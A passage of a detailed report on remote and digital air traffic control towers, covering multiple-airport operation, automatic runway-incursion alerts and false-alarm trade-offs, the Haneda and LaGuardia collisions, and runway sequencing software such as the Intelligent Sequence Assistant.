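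Most of the other evidence comes from SESAR, the European Union's research programme for air traffic management. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Small Airports Benefit from Multiple Remote Tower Services* says that its project PJ05 ran four real-time simulations and one shadow-mode trial, in which controllers follow live traffic without controlling it. The controllers had two or three airports, and CORDIS's *Remote airport tower concept proven and ready for deployment* reports that their workload was neither too high nor too low. Too little work is also a risk, because a controller with nothing to do may stop scanning.

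A controller with a comfortable workload may still not know what is happening at each airport. She may feel relaxed because she has missed something. Testing her awareness requires interrupting the simulation to ask her where the traffic is, or staging a runway incursion at one airport while she is busy with the other.

The number of airports can also be misleading. In one simulation at DLR in Braunschweig, a single controller handled a total of 30 movements an hour at Budapest, Debrecen and the military airfield at Pápa. *Remote Tower Provisional Policy* (2025), from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), points out that most of that traffic was at Budapest. The exercise therefore resembled handling one busy airport and two quiet ones, and provides little evidence about handling three moderately busy ones. One participating controller said the concept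 would need much more research to be safe and useful. Another enjoyed it but thought it needed intensive technical development.

*Supervision of Multiple Remote Tower Centers* (Materne and Friedrich, 2025) reports that recent research shows one controller can safely handle up to three low-traffic airports. That finding depends heavily on what counts as low traffic. SESAR describes a low-density airport as one where two or more aircraft rarely move at once, but it sets no number of movements per hour. IFATCA includes the lack of an agreed definition among its objections.

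### Separate or linked radio frequencies

Operators can link the frequencies of all the airports a controller handles, so that every transmission goes out at each of them. This can reduce the risk of speaking to the wrong airport, because the controller no longer has to select a frequency. Pilots can also hear when she is busy. But they hear clearances meant for aircraft at other airports too. If one airport has a runway 03 and another a runway 05, a pilot who half-hears a landing clearance could take it for his own.

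With separate frequencies, pilots hear only their own airport's calls, but the controller may select the wrong frequency or receive two calls at once. According to IFATCA's *Remote Tower Policy* (2024), SESAR's trials favoured linking the frequencies and including the airport's name in every clearance. Saying the name takes time on a frequency that carries both airports' calls, which is one reason linking works best when both airports are quiet.

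### Moving airports between controllers

A controller can deal with many overlaps herself by delaying an engine start, asking an arriving aircraft to slow down, or holding it in the air until the other runway is clear. Planners can act earlier by delaying a flight before it takes off. When these measures aren't enough, the supervisor can give one of the airports to another controller.

SESAR's follow-up project, Digital Technologies for Tower, developed planning tools for this. According to ATC Network's *ATC Special Bulletin Series* (2023), the software forecasts each controller's workload from the expected arrivals, departures and mix of traffic. If the forecast approaches a critical level, the software notifies the supervisor, who asks the controller whether they need help. The tool then helps the supervisor find a suitable colleague, and the controller transfers an airport to that colleague.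 A Polish controller who took part in the tests reported feeling comfortable with the arrangement because the supervisor helped to balance the work.

Such a forecast is most useful for peaks that build up over half an hour or more. In the worked example, overlaps at the lower traffic level lasted about three and a half minutes, so a two- or three-minute handover would come too late for most of them. The handover also takes attention, since the first controller has to brief the second on every aircraft and vehicle. A forecast based on flight plans won't include a vehicle breakdown or a light aircraft that arrives unannounced.

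Licensing limits which colleagues can take over an airport. EASA reports that experience so far suggests controllers can safely maintain endorsements for three airports at a time. If a centre served 14 airports and each controller held three endorsements, spread evenly, only about one colleague in five could take over any given airport, and that colleague might already be handling two others.

European researchers are looking for ways to let each controller work at more airports, which they call flexible deployment. This differs from multiple mode, in which a controller handles several airports at once, because a controller could hold endorsements for six airports and still serve one at a time. *Flexible Air Traffic Controller Deployment with Artificial Intelligence Based Decision Support*, by Meier, Finke and colleagues, describes the IFAV3 project, which is studying tools to support controllers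 at less familiar airports. The tools include lessons before a shift, live information, recommendations for particular flights and software that carries out routine tasks. The researchers also searched for studies of AI support and kept 52 of the 294 papers they found. Most of the 52 concerned upper airspace, and none directly addressed towers or remote tower centres.

The same project surveyed 38 controllers from across Europe in early summer 2024, before settling the details of the concept. *Using flexible controller validation methods to advance the endorsement practices* (2025) reports their expectations about efficiency, workload, situational awareness, job satisfaction and trust, along with some safety concerns. Since the controllers were judging a proposal, their answers can help identify problems to test for but can't show whether a controller with more endorsements would know each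 airport well enough. For example, a controller who last worked at an airport three weeks ago might apply another airport's procedure there.

### An assistant for the second airport

Swedish researchers have tried giving part of the work to software called the Digital Tower Assistant (DiTA), which handles one simple landing at a quiet airport while the controller concentrates on the busier airport. DiTA sends the pilot routine clearances from a plan that the controller has approved, and checks that the aircraft follows the plan. If the aircraft strays beyond a first margin, DiTA sends the pilot a request to return to the route. Beyond a second margin, it tries to put the aircraft into a holding pattern and notifies the controller, who remains responsible throughout.

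In *Digital Tower Assistant Functionality and Design*, Lundin Palmerius, Henriksson and colleagues tested the idea in a simulator with five experienced Swedish controllers. No working automation existed yet, so a test supervisor triggered DiTA's actions from a keyboard. Before the first run, the controllers learned which data DiTA would monitor and which decisions depended on them. The controllers could change the route and set their own margins.

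In the first scenario, traffic built up at one airport for nine minutes before an aircraft approached the other. A sound and a message prompted the controllers to activate DiTA or handle the aircraft themselves. All five controllers activated it, though some needed several reminders. In the second scenario, DiTA reported an object on the runway and sent the aircraft to a holding pattern. The controllers could switch DiTA off at any time, but all let it handle the approach up to the final landing clearance.

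The reminders point to a difficulty with the concept. A controller needs DiTA most when the other airport has her full attention, which is also when she is most likely to miss the request to activate it. Some controllers also found the sounds hard to hear while they were talking to pilots at the other airport. Activating the plan before traffic builds up might avoid both problems.

Two designers then studied the interviews separately. They concluded that the controllers wanted software that follows known procedures and reports its progress, without inventing its own solutions. They advised against using AI for the core task and recommended a deterministic state machine, a program in which the same conditions always lead to the same next step.

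The controllers also wanted most of the information hidden during operation. The final design therefore shows the data sources and margins while controllers prepare and learn, but only the route, decision points and clearances while they work. Some demand for a simpler display was to be expected, because the researchers had deliberately put too much on the screen, reasoning that people find it easier to say what to remove than what to add. The demand was also not unanimous, since one controller followed DiTA's whole exchange with the pilot, including the pressure values.

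The study doesn't show that DiTA reduces workload or preserves situational awareness. It had no comparison without DiTA, involved one assisted aircraft at a time, and left the eye-tracking data for later analysis. Watching DiTA could also use up some of the attention that the software frees.

### The argument between providers and controllers

Service providers want multiple mode mainly because single mode may save too little. IFATCA quotes a 2019 report by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, which found that remote tower centres reach their full savings only if they serve airports simultaneously. According to the eATM Portal, which sets out Europe's plans for modernising air traffic management, multiple mode is expected to need up to 25 per cent fewer controllers than single remote towers. No centre has yet demonstrated this reduction over years of service. Providers can also argue that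 a controller at a very quiet airport gets little practice, and that colleagues in a shared centre can help in an emergency.

IFATCA has opposed multiple mode since 2014. International procedures require a tower controller to keep a continuous watch on all traffic at and near the airport, and to tell a pilot without delay if, for example, the wheels aren't down. The federation argues that a controller who is watching a take-off at another airport may notice such a problem too late. It cites a landing at Tulsa in which a cargo aircraft lined up with the wrong parallel runway and the controller, who had not monitored the whole approach, missed the chance to warn the crew.

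That case shows why continuous watching matters, but it happened at a single airport. IFATCA also says that people can track only about four moving objects, but that limit comes from laboratory tasks and would apply equally to one airport with five aircraft. IFATCA's argument is stronger when it concerns difficulties that a second airport adds. A controller has to remember two sets of procedures and two similar runway layouts. She also has to adjust to two camera positions, because an aircraft of the same type looks larger at the airport where the camera is closer. And if an aircraft goes around at one airport and needs instructions, she has to look away from an arrival at the other, whose pilot doesn't know that anything is wrong.

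At IFATCA's 2024 conference, most, and perhaps all, of its member associations still opposed multiple mode. They feared that a flat refusal would exclude them from decisions about it, so the provisional policy they accepted says that IFATCA does not "currently" support multiple mode and lists what is missing, including human-factors research, plans for system failures and answers to pilots' concerns. In *Safe Skies*, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) similarly asks for proof of safety before any authority approves multiple mode.

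EASA says there is enough information to guide the safe introduction of one controller handling several airports, but IFATCA's technical committee says it could not find the documents behind this claim. The two are partly answering different questions. EASA considers the evidence sufficient for writing guidance and leaves each provider to prove that its own combination of airports is safe. IFATCA wants general evidence that the concept works before providers start making those local cases.

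### What European guidance asks for

EASA sets no maximum number of airports per controller. It recommends multiple mode only when the provider is certain that controllers can manage the workload and complexity. The provider has to assess the specific combination of airports, including their traffic, weather, terrain and runway directions, and estimate how often aircraft will move at more than one airport at the same time. It also needs procedures for splitting the airports between controllers when workload rises, and the national authority must approve them. EASA advises gaining experience in single mode first, although a local safety assessment may justify skipping this.

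EASA stresses that its guidance is not binding, but the European regulations behind it, on safety assessment and licensing, are binding. When EASA issued the current text in March 2023, no multiple-mode service was in operation, and support for such a service was based on trials with two low-density airports. EASA's January 2026 compilation contains no later issue of the guidance. The UK CAA's *Remote tower operations* (2021) adopted the European text in force at the end of 2020, so it lacks the 2023 changes.

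EASA also makes no recommendation on pairing an airport that has air traffic control with one that has only a flight information service, because nobody had tested the combination. When traffic overlaps, a controller can tell an arriving aircraft to hold. A flight information officer cannot give that instruction, but can inform the pilot of a delay or coordinate with a neighbouring unit.

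## Setting up automatic detection and alerts

A controller looks at only a small part of the panorama at any moment, however many airports she handles. Detection software can check every camera picture all the time. Andy Taylor of NATS told Future Airport that the software monitors the full 360-degree view for specified events and flags where the controller should look.

The software may miss a hazard, or it may raise so many false alerts that controllers start ignoring them. Whoever sets it up has to trade one problem against the other.

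### From the camera picture to the alarm

Suppose a maintenance vehicle drives past the holding line while an aircraft is on final approach. An object-detection model, usually a neural network trained on many labelled pictures, processes each camera image. It draws a box around the vehicle, assigns it a class and gives the result a confidence score. Engineers set a cut-off score, and the software discards any box that scores below it. A low cut-off keeps faint objects, but also birds and reflections.

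The software then links the boxes in successive images into a track, which gives the vehicle's speed and direction. When the vehicle moves from one camera's view into the next, the software must join the two tracks, or it may lose the vehicle or count it twice. If two vehicles drive close together, their boxes can merge into one and separate again.

Converting a vehicle's position in the camera image into a position on the airfield is difficult because a small error in the image can become a large one on the ground. For a camera with 32 pixels per degree on a 30-metre mast, a sideways error of one pixel shifts the estimated position of a vehicle one kilometre away by half a metre. A one-pixel error up or down shifts it by about 18 metres, because the camera views the ground at a shallow angle. At two kilometres, that shift grows to 73 metres, which could place a waiting vehicle on the runway.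 Designers therefore put extra cameras near the runway or combine the camera track with radar and transponder data, which also supply the vehicle's identity.

The software then compares its detections with the clearances that the controller has recorded on her electronic strips. Without this comparison, it cannot distinguish a vehicle that has permission to be on the runway from one that has strayed there.

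The last decision can follow a fixed rule, such as "raise an alert if anything is past the holding line and an arrival is less than 45 seconds away". Inspectors can check such a rule case by case. A learned model could take more into account, such as whether the vehicle is already leaving, but its behaviour in an unusual case is harder to predict. Taylor says that NATS deploys only "closed" models, which do not keep learning in operation. The version in service is therefore the one engineers tested, although they have to retrain and retest it if the airport changes.

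Finally, the controller has to notice the alert, which may be a coloured box, a sound or both. By then several seconds may have passed. Waiting two seconds to confirm a track prevents many false alerts from birds and reflections, but it also delays real alerts by two seconds.

### Checking clearances and readbacks

Controllers sometimes give a clearance by radio before updating the strip, so the recorded clearances can be out of date. Speech recognition could keep the record current by transcribing each radio call and extracting the call sign, the instruction and the place. The software can also compare the instruction with the pilot's readback and flag a mismatch, for example if the controller said "hold short" and the pilot answered "cross". It can compare clearances with each other too, such as permission to land on a runway with permission to drive across it.

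There is little published evidence from towers. In *The Art of Intelligence in Digital Towers*, Rueckert, a vice president of the supplier Searidge Technologies, writes that the company's AI framework, Aimee, can monitor pilots' transmissions and highlight errors. He gives no error rate.

Small error rates add up. If the software misreads 2 per cent of exchanges and each movement involves six of them, 11 per cent of movements contain at least one misreading. At an airport with 200 movements a day, that could produce more than twenty false flags. When two people transmit at once, there may be nothing intelligible to transcribe. A pilot can also read an instruction back correctly and still misunderstand it, as happened at Haneda.

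### The trial at Heathrow

Heathrow's control tower is 87 metres high. On 15 to 20 days a year it disappears into low cloud, although the runways below may be clear. The controllers then have to rely on radar, which cuts the landing rate by 20 per cent, according to NATS's *Challenging our digital tower assumptions* (2019).

The reduction arises because the controller needs to know that one aircraft has left the runway before the next one lands. A transponder reports only one point on the aircraft, so it does not show the controller where the tail is. NATS and Searidge put cameras around the runway exits, below the cloud, and the Aimee system analyses their images. Rueckert says it has learnt to recognise when every part of an aircraft has left the runway. The controllers stay in the conventional tower and use the system only for this check.

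Software that detects whether a runway is clear can make two errors, with very different consequences. If it reports that a clear runway is still occupied, the next aircraft may have to go around. If it reports that the runway is clear while an aircraft's tail is still over it, the controller may let another aircraft land.

NATS opened its laboratory in the tower in January 2019 and announced that it was testing whether the cameras could recover the lost capacity. In a later article, Rueckert wrote that the system was still on trial and could "potentially" provide 20 per cent more landing capacity on low-visibility days. NATS had already given 20 per cent as the size of the loss, so this figure appears to be the capacity that could be recovered, not a measured gain. Over a year, it would add about 1 per cent to Heathrow's landings.

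Neither account reports how many landings the software assessed, how often it was wrong or whether a regulator has approved it for live use. Even if it assessed 10,000 landings without ever marking an occupied runway as clear, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,300 landings, or about one error a week at a busy airport.

In the Future Airport interview, NATS also claims that giving people or AI more information improves the accuracy of outcomes by 14 per cent. The figure comes from NATS's own analysis, and the article does not identify the outcomes it measured.

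### Why most alerts can be false

An alerting system can be accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it goes off. Suppose that one movement in 10,000 involves a real hazard, that the system detects 99 per cent of hazards, and that it raises a false alert on 0.5 per cent of safe movements. In 10,000 movements it will detect the one hazard almost certainly, and it will raise about 50 false alerts. The share of alerts that are real is:

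(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.005) = 1.9%

At an airport with 200 movements a day, this means one false alert a day and one real alert every fifty days. A controller who handles a sixth of that traffic would see a real alert about every ten months, and about fifty false ones in that time.

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alerts, but the system then misses more hazards. The table shows this trade-off for a million movements, of which 100 are hazardous. The figures are based on the assumption that the software gives each movement a danger score, and that the scores of safe and hazardous movements follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The second row is the example above.

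| False alerts on safe movements | Number of false alerts | Hazards detected | Hazards missed | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 99 | 1 | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 96.5 | 3.5 | 8.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 88 | 12 | 47% |

For about half the alerts to be real, the operator has to accept missing one hazard in eight. Actual scores won't follow bell curves exactly and are likely to differ from them most in the rarest cases, so an operator needs data from its own airport to fill in such a table.

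Better evidence improves the trade-off between false alerts and missed hazards. If a camera system and a radar system each had the error rates in the example, and their errors were independent, an alert requiring both would be false only 25 times in a million movements. It would still detect 98 of the 100 hazards, and four in five alerts would be real. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because heavy rain can degrade a camera and a radar at the same time. If both systems are required, the failure of either one can also prevent an alert.

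The detection rate is hard to verify in service. To be 95 per cent confident that a system detects at least 99 per cent of hazards, an operator would have to see it detect 299 in a row. At one hazard in 10,000 movements, that takes three million movements, or 41 years at the airport with 200 a day. Operators therefore have to stage hazards with real vehicles or simulate them, and the result depends on how closely the staged or simulated hazards resemble real ones.

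### Whether false alerts make controllers ignore real ones

The best-known field study of false alerts in air traffic control found no "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms respond slowly or not at all to a real one. In 2009, the psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues examined records of 495 conflict alerts from en-route centres in the United States. About 45 per cent of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that the unanswered alerts were real conflicts or that these controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

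This suggests that experienced controllers can tell many false alerts from real ones when they already have a good picture of the traffic. The finding is less reassuring for towers, because more than half of those alerts were real, compared with one in fifty in the worked example. En-route controllers also see both aircraft on the display that shows the alert, while a tower controller may be looking out at the runway when a warning appears on a screen beside her.

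### What happened at Haneda

On the evening of 2 January 2024, a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 landed at Tokyo's Haneda airport and hit a Japan Coast Guard Dash 8 that was standing on the runway. Five of the six people on the Dash 8 died, and all 379 on the Airbus escaped. Haneda has a conventional tower, but it also had working software that monitored whether the runway was occupied.

The monitoring system described in the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024) combined radar with multilateration, which locates an aircraft by comparing when its transponder signal reaches several receivers. The software issued a warning if anything was on the runway side of the holding line during the last 48 seconds before an arrival was due to cross the start of the runway. It added safety margins for position errors, so it could warn even when nothing overlapped.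 It could also warn during normal operations, when an aircraft was properly on the runway and about to leave it.

The report's times show how long the warning was available.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:45:14 | The controller tells the Dash 8 that it is "number one" and to taxi to holding point C5. Its first officer reads this back correctly. |
| 17:46:11 | A radar unit asks the controller to accept arrivals closer together. The controller checks the departures on the airport surface display and declines. |
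| 17:46:13 | The Dash 8 crosses the holding line. |
| 17:46:20 | The runway warning begins. |
| 17:46:46 | The Dash 8 is lined up on the runway. |
| 17:47:12 | A colleague in the radar room asks what is happening with the Airbus. |
| 17:47:27 | The aircraft collide. |

The warning was therefore on display for 67 seconds before the collision. It turned the runway yellow on the surface display and changed the colour of the two aircraft's labels, but made no sound. The controller had checked that display at about the time the warning began, to answer a question about traffic fifteen minutes ahead.

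The runway controller told investigators that the system was hard to rely on because it sometimes warned when there was no overlap, and it had no sound. The ground controller thought that its warnings often had nothing to do with what was on the runway. The tower coordinator did not normally expect to act on its warnings. None of the three recalled seeing a warning that evening.

These statements are consistent with a cry-wolf effect but don't establish one. The controllers may have learned to disregard the yellow runway, or they may have been looking elsewhere when the silent display changed colour. People also explain themselves differently after an accident than before it. The right remedy depends on the cause, since a sound would help a controller who had not noticed the warning but might only annoy one who had stopped believing it.

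Japan already had a similar system with a different design at New Chitose, where the defence ministry runs the tower. Since 2013 it had used sound, with a different tone for each of three levels of danger. Separate tones let a system signal a possible overlap quietly and keep the most insistent sound for the worst cases.

Haneda's tower also had no rule for what controllers should do when the warning appeared, no formal training on it and no material explaining what triggered it. The Japan News' *Aircraft Collision at Haneda Airport* (2026), an editorial, accuses the controller of neglecting their duty. That accusation is hard to reconcile with the coordinator's statement, which suggests that disregarding the display was normal practice in the tower.

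In its second interim report (2025), the Board says it is examining parallels with a 2001 near-collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft off the coast of Shizuoka. A conflict alert had activated then too, but controllers had no rules for responding to it and had not been taught when it might not work as designed. The Board is also looking at whether the aviation authority reviewed the Haneda system after introducing it and collected controllers' complaints. The tower had a position for monitoring aircraft movements, but the person in it normally watched a different runway.

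The colleague in the radar room had seen on a surface display that the Dash 8 was on the runway, and asked whether the Airbus would go around. But the question mentioned only the Airbus, whose approach looked normal, and the runway controller did not understand what prompted it. A call of "aircraft on the runway at C5" would have identified the hazard. An automatic alert that sounds a general alarm without indicating where to look also fails to identify the hazard.

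Checking the readback would not have helped, because it was correct, but the captain remembered an instruction to line up on the runway. Software that compared the aircraft's position with its clearance could have raised an alert as soon as the Dash 8 crossed the line, without raising alerts for aircraft that had permission to enter.

Nordot reported that within days of the accident, the transport ministry arranged for staff to watch the alert display constantly. The system has since gained an audible alarm, according to The Japan News. Japan's *Updates of Measures to Prevent Runway Incursions* (September 2026) reports that the government has strengthened the controllers' alerts at eight major airports and that the investigation is still open. The paper gives no figures for false alerts before or after the change, so it is not yet clear whether controllers now find the warnings more credible.

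### Directing the controller's attention

Controllers may not notice a warning on a display, so researchers have tried putting it where they are already looking. Bagassi, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual/augmented reality-based human–machine interface and interaction modes in airport control towers*, tested this in a simulator of the conventional tower at Bologna. Ten experienced controllers worked in pairs, one handling ground traffic and the other the runway. They wore see-through glasses that placed labels beside the aircraft and, in poor visibility, added outlines of the runway and taxiways.

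In one test, a vehicle began a runway inspection without permission while an aircraft was on the runway. With the glasses, the aircraft's label turned red and an alarm sounded from the aircraft's direction. The alarm was included partly because the glasses can display images only in a narrow part of the wearer's view. The table compares sessions using ordinary equipment with these sessions and with separate sessions that used labels alone.

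| Measure | Ordinary equipment | With glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Runway controllers' reaction time to the incursion | 14 s | 9 s |
| Time runway controllers spent head-up, incursion test | 48% | 74% |
| Physical workload out of 7, both positions, incursion test | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Time ground controllers spent head-up, labels only | 39% | 82% |
| Ground controllers' own rating of their awareness, labels only | 10.0 | 7.4 |

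Reaction times fell by 36 per cent. Bagassi and colleagues write that they fell by "almost 65%", but the new time was 64 per cent of the original. Only five runway controllers contributed to the averages, and each did the session with ordinary equipment first, so some of the improvement may come from having already met a similar incursion. The red label and the sound also came at the same time, so the test cannot show which of them helped.

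The ground controllers' results are less encouraging. They spent twice as much time with their heads up but felt less aware of the traffic. A controller whose head is up may be looking at a label rather than the airfield behind it, and the controllers complained that labels sometimes overlapped and covered the scene. In an earlier simulation by Gürlük and colleagues, which Bagassi and colleagues cite, augmented reality improved controllers' performance but also contributed to overconfidence.

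Labels on a digital tower's screens avoid the headset's weight and narrow field of view, but they still add clutter. Showing an alert label only when there is an alert can limit this, with a directional sound like the one that drew controllers' gaze in the Muret experiment. None of these trials exposed controllers to weeks of false alerts, so they can't show whether a red label would still attract attention after repeated false alerts.

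### When no alert comes

On 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York struck a fire truck, killing both pilots and injuring 39 people. The tower had cleared the truck to cross the runway when the jet was descending through 100 feet, according to Wilder (2026), in *ASDE-X Failed To Alert in LaGuardia Runway Collision*. ASDE-X, the airport's surface surveillance system, gave the controllers no alert.

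The truck was the first in a convoy, and the vehicles had no transponders. AVweb reported that an early briefing by the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, attributed the failure to vehicles merging and separating on the system's display. The system could not form a track of high enough confidence, so it could not connect the truck's track with the jet's, according to the preliminary report as quoted by FOD News. Requiring reliable tracks reduces false alerts, but here it seems to have prevented a real one. Cameras could have followed vehicles without transponders, but a tight convoy can also merge into one object in a camera image.

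The collision also shows how little time an alert may leave. The truck entered the runway less than 20 seconds before the impact, and the Board's chair said that more work was needed to determine whether an alert could have prevented it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). AVweb's *NTSB Prelim* reports that one controller was handling both the ground and runway frequencies because of another emergency. The controller called for the truck to stop, but a firefighter on board who heard "stop, stop, stop" did not know whom it was for, according to PBS News' *NTSB says firefighter heard 'stop, stop' before LaGuardia collision* (2026).

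The runway entrance lights, a different safeguard, did work. They act as red stop lights for crossing traffic and were on until about three seconds before the collision. They respond to the aircraft using the runway, so they do not need a track of the vehicle about to cross. But the truck's crew had the controller's spoken permission to cross, which contradicted the lights. Software that compared the landing and crossing clearances might have caught the conflict without a track of the truck if it had transcribed both correctly within a few seconds, but nobody has shown that it would have.

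Investigators expected to need 12 to 24 months for their final report. The lack of transponders was already a known problem. In May 2025 the FAA had recommended that airports with ASDE-X fit transmitters to emergency and other vehicles that use the runways and taxiways, but it left the decision to the airports. From 31 March 2026, nine days after the collision in New York, Japan required such transmitters on vehicles that approach the runways of its major airports.

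## Setting up sequencing recommendations

Sequencing software works further ahead than an alert. It proposes a runway order for aircraft minutes before any two of them could come into conflict. The proposed order depends on the predicted times, limits and goal used in the calculation, so whoever introduces the software has to check all three at their own airport.

### How the software chooses an order

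The software starts by predicting when each aircraft could first use the runway. For an arrival, this depends on its distance, speed and remaining route. For a departure, it depends on when the aircraft leaves its stand and how long it takes to taxi.

The software also applies limits on how closely aircraft may follow one another. Wings leave swirling air behind them, called wake turbulence, and a medium aircraft must wait longer behind a heavy one than the other way round. Each aircraft also occupies the runway, often for about a minute when landing. An optimiser scores the possible orders within these limits, and the software proposes the best one. If an arrival speeds up or a crew is slow to start its engines, the software recalculates.

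Engineers can write the problem as a few conditions. Let tᵢ be the time at which aircraft i uses the runway, rᵢ the earliest time it could do so, and sᵢⱼ the time that must pass if aircraft j follows aircraft i. Then:

- tᵢ ≥ rᵢ for every aircraft
- tⱼ ≥ tᵢ + sᵢⱼ whenever i goes before j

One common goal is to make the last of these times as early as possible. Ten aircraft can use a runway in 3,628,800 orders, so optimisers use methods that rule out whole groups of orders at once. Mixed-integer linear programming is a widely used method that combines yes-or-no choices, such as whether aircraft i goes before aircraft j, with times that can take any value.

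### Two heavy and two medium aircraft

Suppose two heavy aircraft (H) and two medium ones (M) are waiting to take off. A medium behind a heavy must wait 120 seconds, and every other pair needs 60. In the order H-M-H-M, the gaps are 120, 60 and 120 seconds, so the last aircraft takes off 300 seconds after the first. In the order M-M-H-H, no medium follows a heavy, so all three gaps are 60 seconds and the total is 180, two minutes less.

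Now suppose one of the heavies has a slot, a window in which it must take off to avoid adding to congestion elsewhere. The slot closes 60 seconds after the first take-off. Under M-M-H-H, that heavy would take off after 120 seconds at the earliest, so it would miss its slot and might then wait much longer for a new one. The other five patterns all meet the slot. H-M-H-M still takes 300 seconds, and the other four take 240. Of those four, M-H-H-M has the shortest average wait, at 105 seconds.

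The best order changes again if a broken-down tug blocks the taxiway and holds both medium aircraft back for three minutes. The heavies should then go first, because the wake separation behind the second heavy ends just as the first medium reaches the runway.

| Situation | Best order | Take-off times in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| All four ready, no slot | M-M-H-H | 0, 60, 120, 180 |
| One heavy must leave within 60 seconds | M-H-H-M | 0, 60, 120, 240 |
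| Both mediums blocked for 180 seconds | H-H-M-M | 0, 60, 180, 240 |

If the software has no data on the slot or the blockage, it will keep recommending M-M-H-H. A controller who followed that order during the blockage would keep two heavy aircraft waiting at an empty runway, and the last aircraft would leave after 360 seconds instead of 240.

### Wrong predictions and wrong orders

Designers may use a learned model to predict the times and a conventional optimiser to choose the order. The two parts fail in different ways, so they need different tests.

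Suppose a departure needs a gap of 90 seconds before the next landing. The model predicts 100 seconds, but a tailwind that was rare in its training data brings the arrival in after 80. The optimiser worked correctly but relied on a wrong prediction, and the arrival has to go around. An operator can check for such errors by comparing predicted with actual landing times. It should do this separately for each runway direction, wind and aircraft type, because a small average error can hide large errors in unusual conditions.

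In the blockage example, the predictions for a clear taxiway may be excellent, but the optimiser lacks a limit it needs, so more training data on landing times would not help. Engineers can check the optimiser itself by listing every possible order for three or four aircraft and confirming that it finds the best one. Controllers then have to judge whether that order would work at the airport.

Prediction errors also make a cautious tool require longer gaps. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 seconds, a gap that looks exactly long enough will turn out too short half the time. Adding a buffer of 25 seconds reduces this to about 5 per cent, and 35 seconds reduces it to 1 per cent. But adding 35 seconds for each of fifteen departures uses nearly nine minutes of runway time.

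### Arrival and departure managers

For decades, airports have used sequencing software that does not rely on learned models. One such program, the arrival manager, predicts when inbound flights will reach the runway, puts them in order and recommends how much time each should lose or gain. The recommendations go to approach controllers, who guide aircraft towards the airport before the tower takes over.

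A departure manager works backwards from a planned take-off time. If a flight is due to take off at 10:30 and needs 5 minutes to push back and start its engines and 12 to taxi, it should leave its stand at 10:13. Until then it can wait with its engines off. Pushback times also determine much of the runway order, because at many airports departing aircraft cannot overtake each other in the queue. A recommendation of M-M-H-H cannot be followed once a heavy has reached the front.

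The taxi time in that calculation is more accurate if it is based on the route the aircraft will take. Europe's ATM Master Plan (2022) includes departure sequencing supported by route planning and gives regulators from 2016 to the end of 2025 to approve the procedures.

Tang and Abbass (2018) write in *Behavioral Learning of Aircraft Landing Sequencing* that even at airports with an optimiser, the landing order controllers use differs significantly from the one it proposes, because conditions change so quickly. This difference does not show which order was better. The controller may have known about a blockage or missed a chance to save two minutes.

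Newer projects add learned models to approach control. CORDIS's *Terminal Airspace Digital Assistant* describes TADA, which uses machine learning and controllers' past decisions to recommend actions near busy airports. CORDIS's *Enhancing final approach management with AI* describes ORCI, which is meant to help controllers time the turns that space aircraft out before landing. Neither is a tower tool. An airport considering a learned tool for its tower should compare it with an existing arrival or departure manager as well as with unaided controllers, because much of the benefit may come from ordinary optimisation.

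### The Intelligent Sequence Assistant

The Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA) is the most fully described sequencing assistant for a tower. HAIKU, a research project funded by the European Union, developed it for Alicante, a Spanish airport with one runway. It has not gone into operation there, according to *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026).

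The project's plans for the tower seem to have changed. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes an assistant for remote towers that could take certain actions unless the controller vetoed them. The prototype for Alicante only makes recommendations, and the controller gives every clearance. Results from the prototype therefore provide little evidence about an assistant that acts unless vetoed.

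ISA receives each aircraft's position, track and airspeed every second. Its other inputs include aircraft types, parking stands, departure slots, clearances and the state of the runway (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, 2025). The controller can adjust the time between consecutive flights.

A machine-learning model predicts how many seconds remain until each arrival lands. It uses XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The developers trained one model for each runway direction on about 1,000 hours of simulator sessions, with roughly 10,000 landings and 10,000 departures. A separate optimiser looks for the order of arrivals and departures that frees the runway soonest. Controllers from Alicante helped define the optimiser's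 limits.

Stroeve and colleagues give an example in which one aircraft is due to land, a second to take off after it, and a third to land after that. The third approaches too fast, which leaves too little room for the departure, so ISA moves the third aircraft ahead of it. On the electronic flight strips, the aircraft's new position appears in a magenta box with an upward arrow, the position numbers blink, and a short text reads "BAW412 approaching too fast".

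The controller has no accept or reject button. If she disagrees, she selects the departing aircraft and clears it for take-off, and ISA changes the order back. If she agrees, she follows the new order. If she does nothing, the numbers stop blinking after ten seconds and the new order stays on the strips. Not having to confirm the order saves her a click, but an order she never noticed looks the same as one she accepted.

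### Explanations in four layers

ISA's explanations come in layers, so a busy controller can read one line and a supervisor can examine the details later. The idea comes from construal level theory, a psychological theory that people tend to picture distant events in general terms and near ones in concrete detail.

*Construal level theory in the design of informational systems* (McDermott and Folds, 2022) presents a model that, as Venditti and colleagues describe it, has six levels, from a ten-second summary to a full record that takes more than an hour to absorb. The ISA team shortened the reading times and, after an early session with controllers, removed unneeded levels.

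| Layer | What it contains | When | Intended reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected arrivals and departures | Before or during work | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | Position in the sequence and the main reason for a change | During work | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data and steps that led to the change | During work | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | Log of all changes in the session | After work | 1 to 5 minutes |

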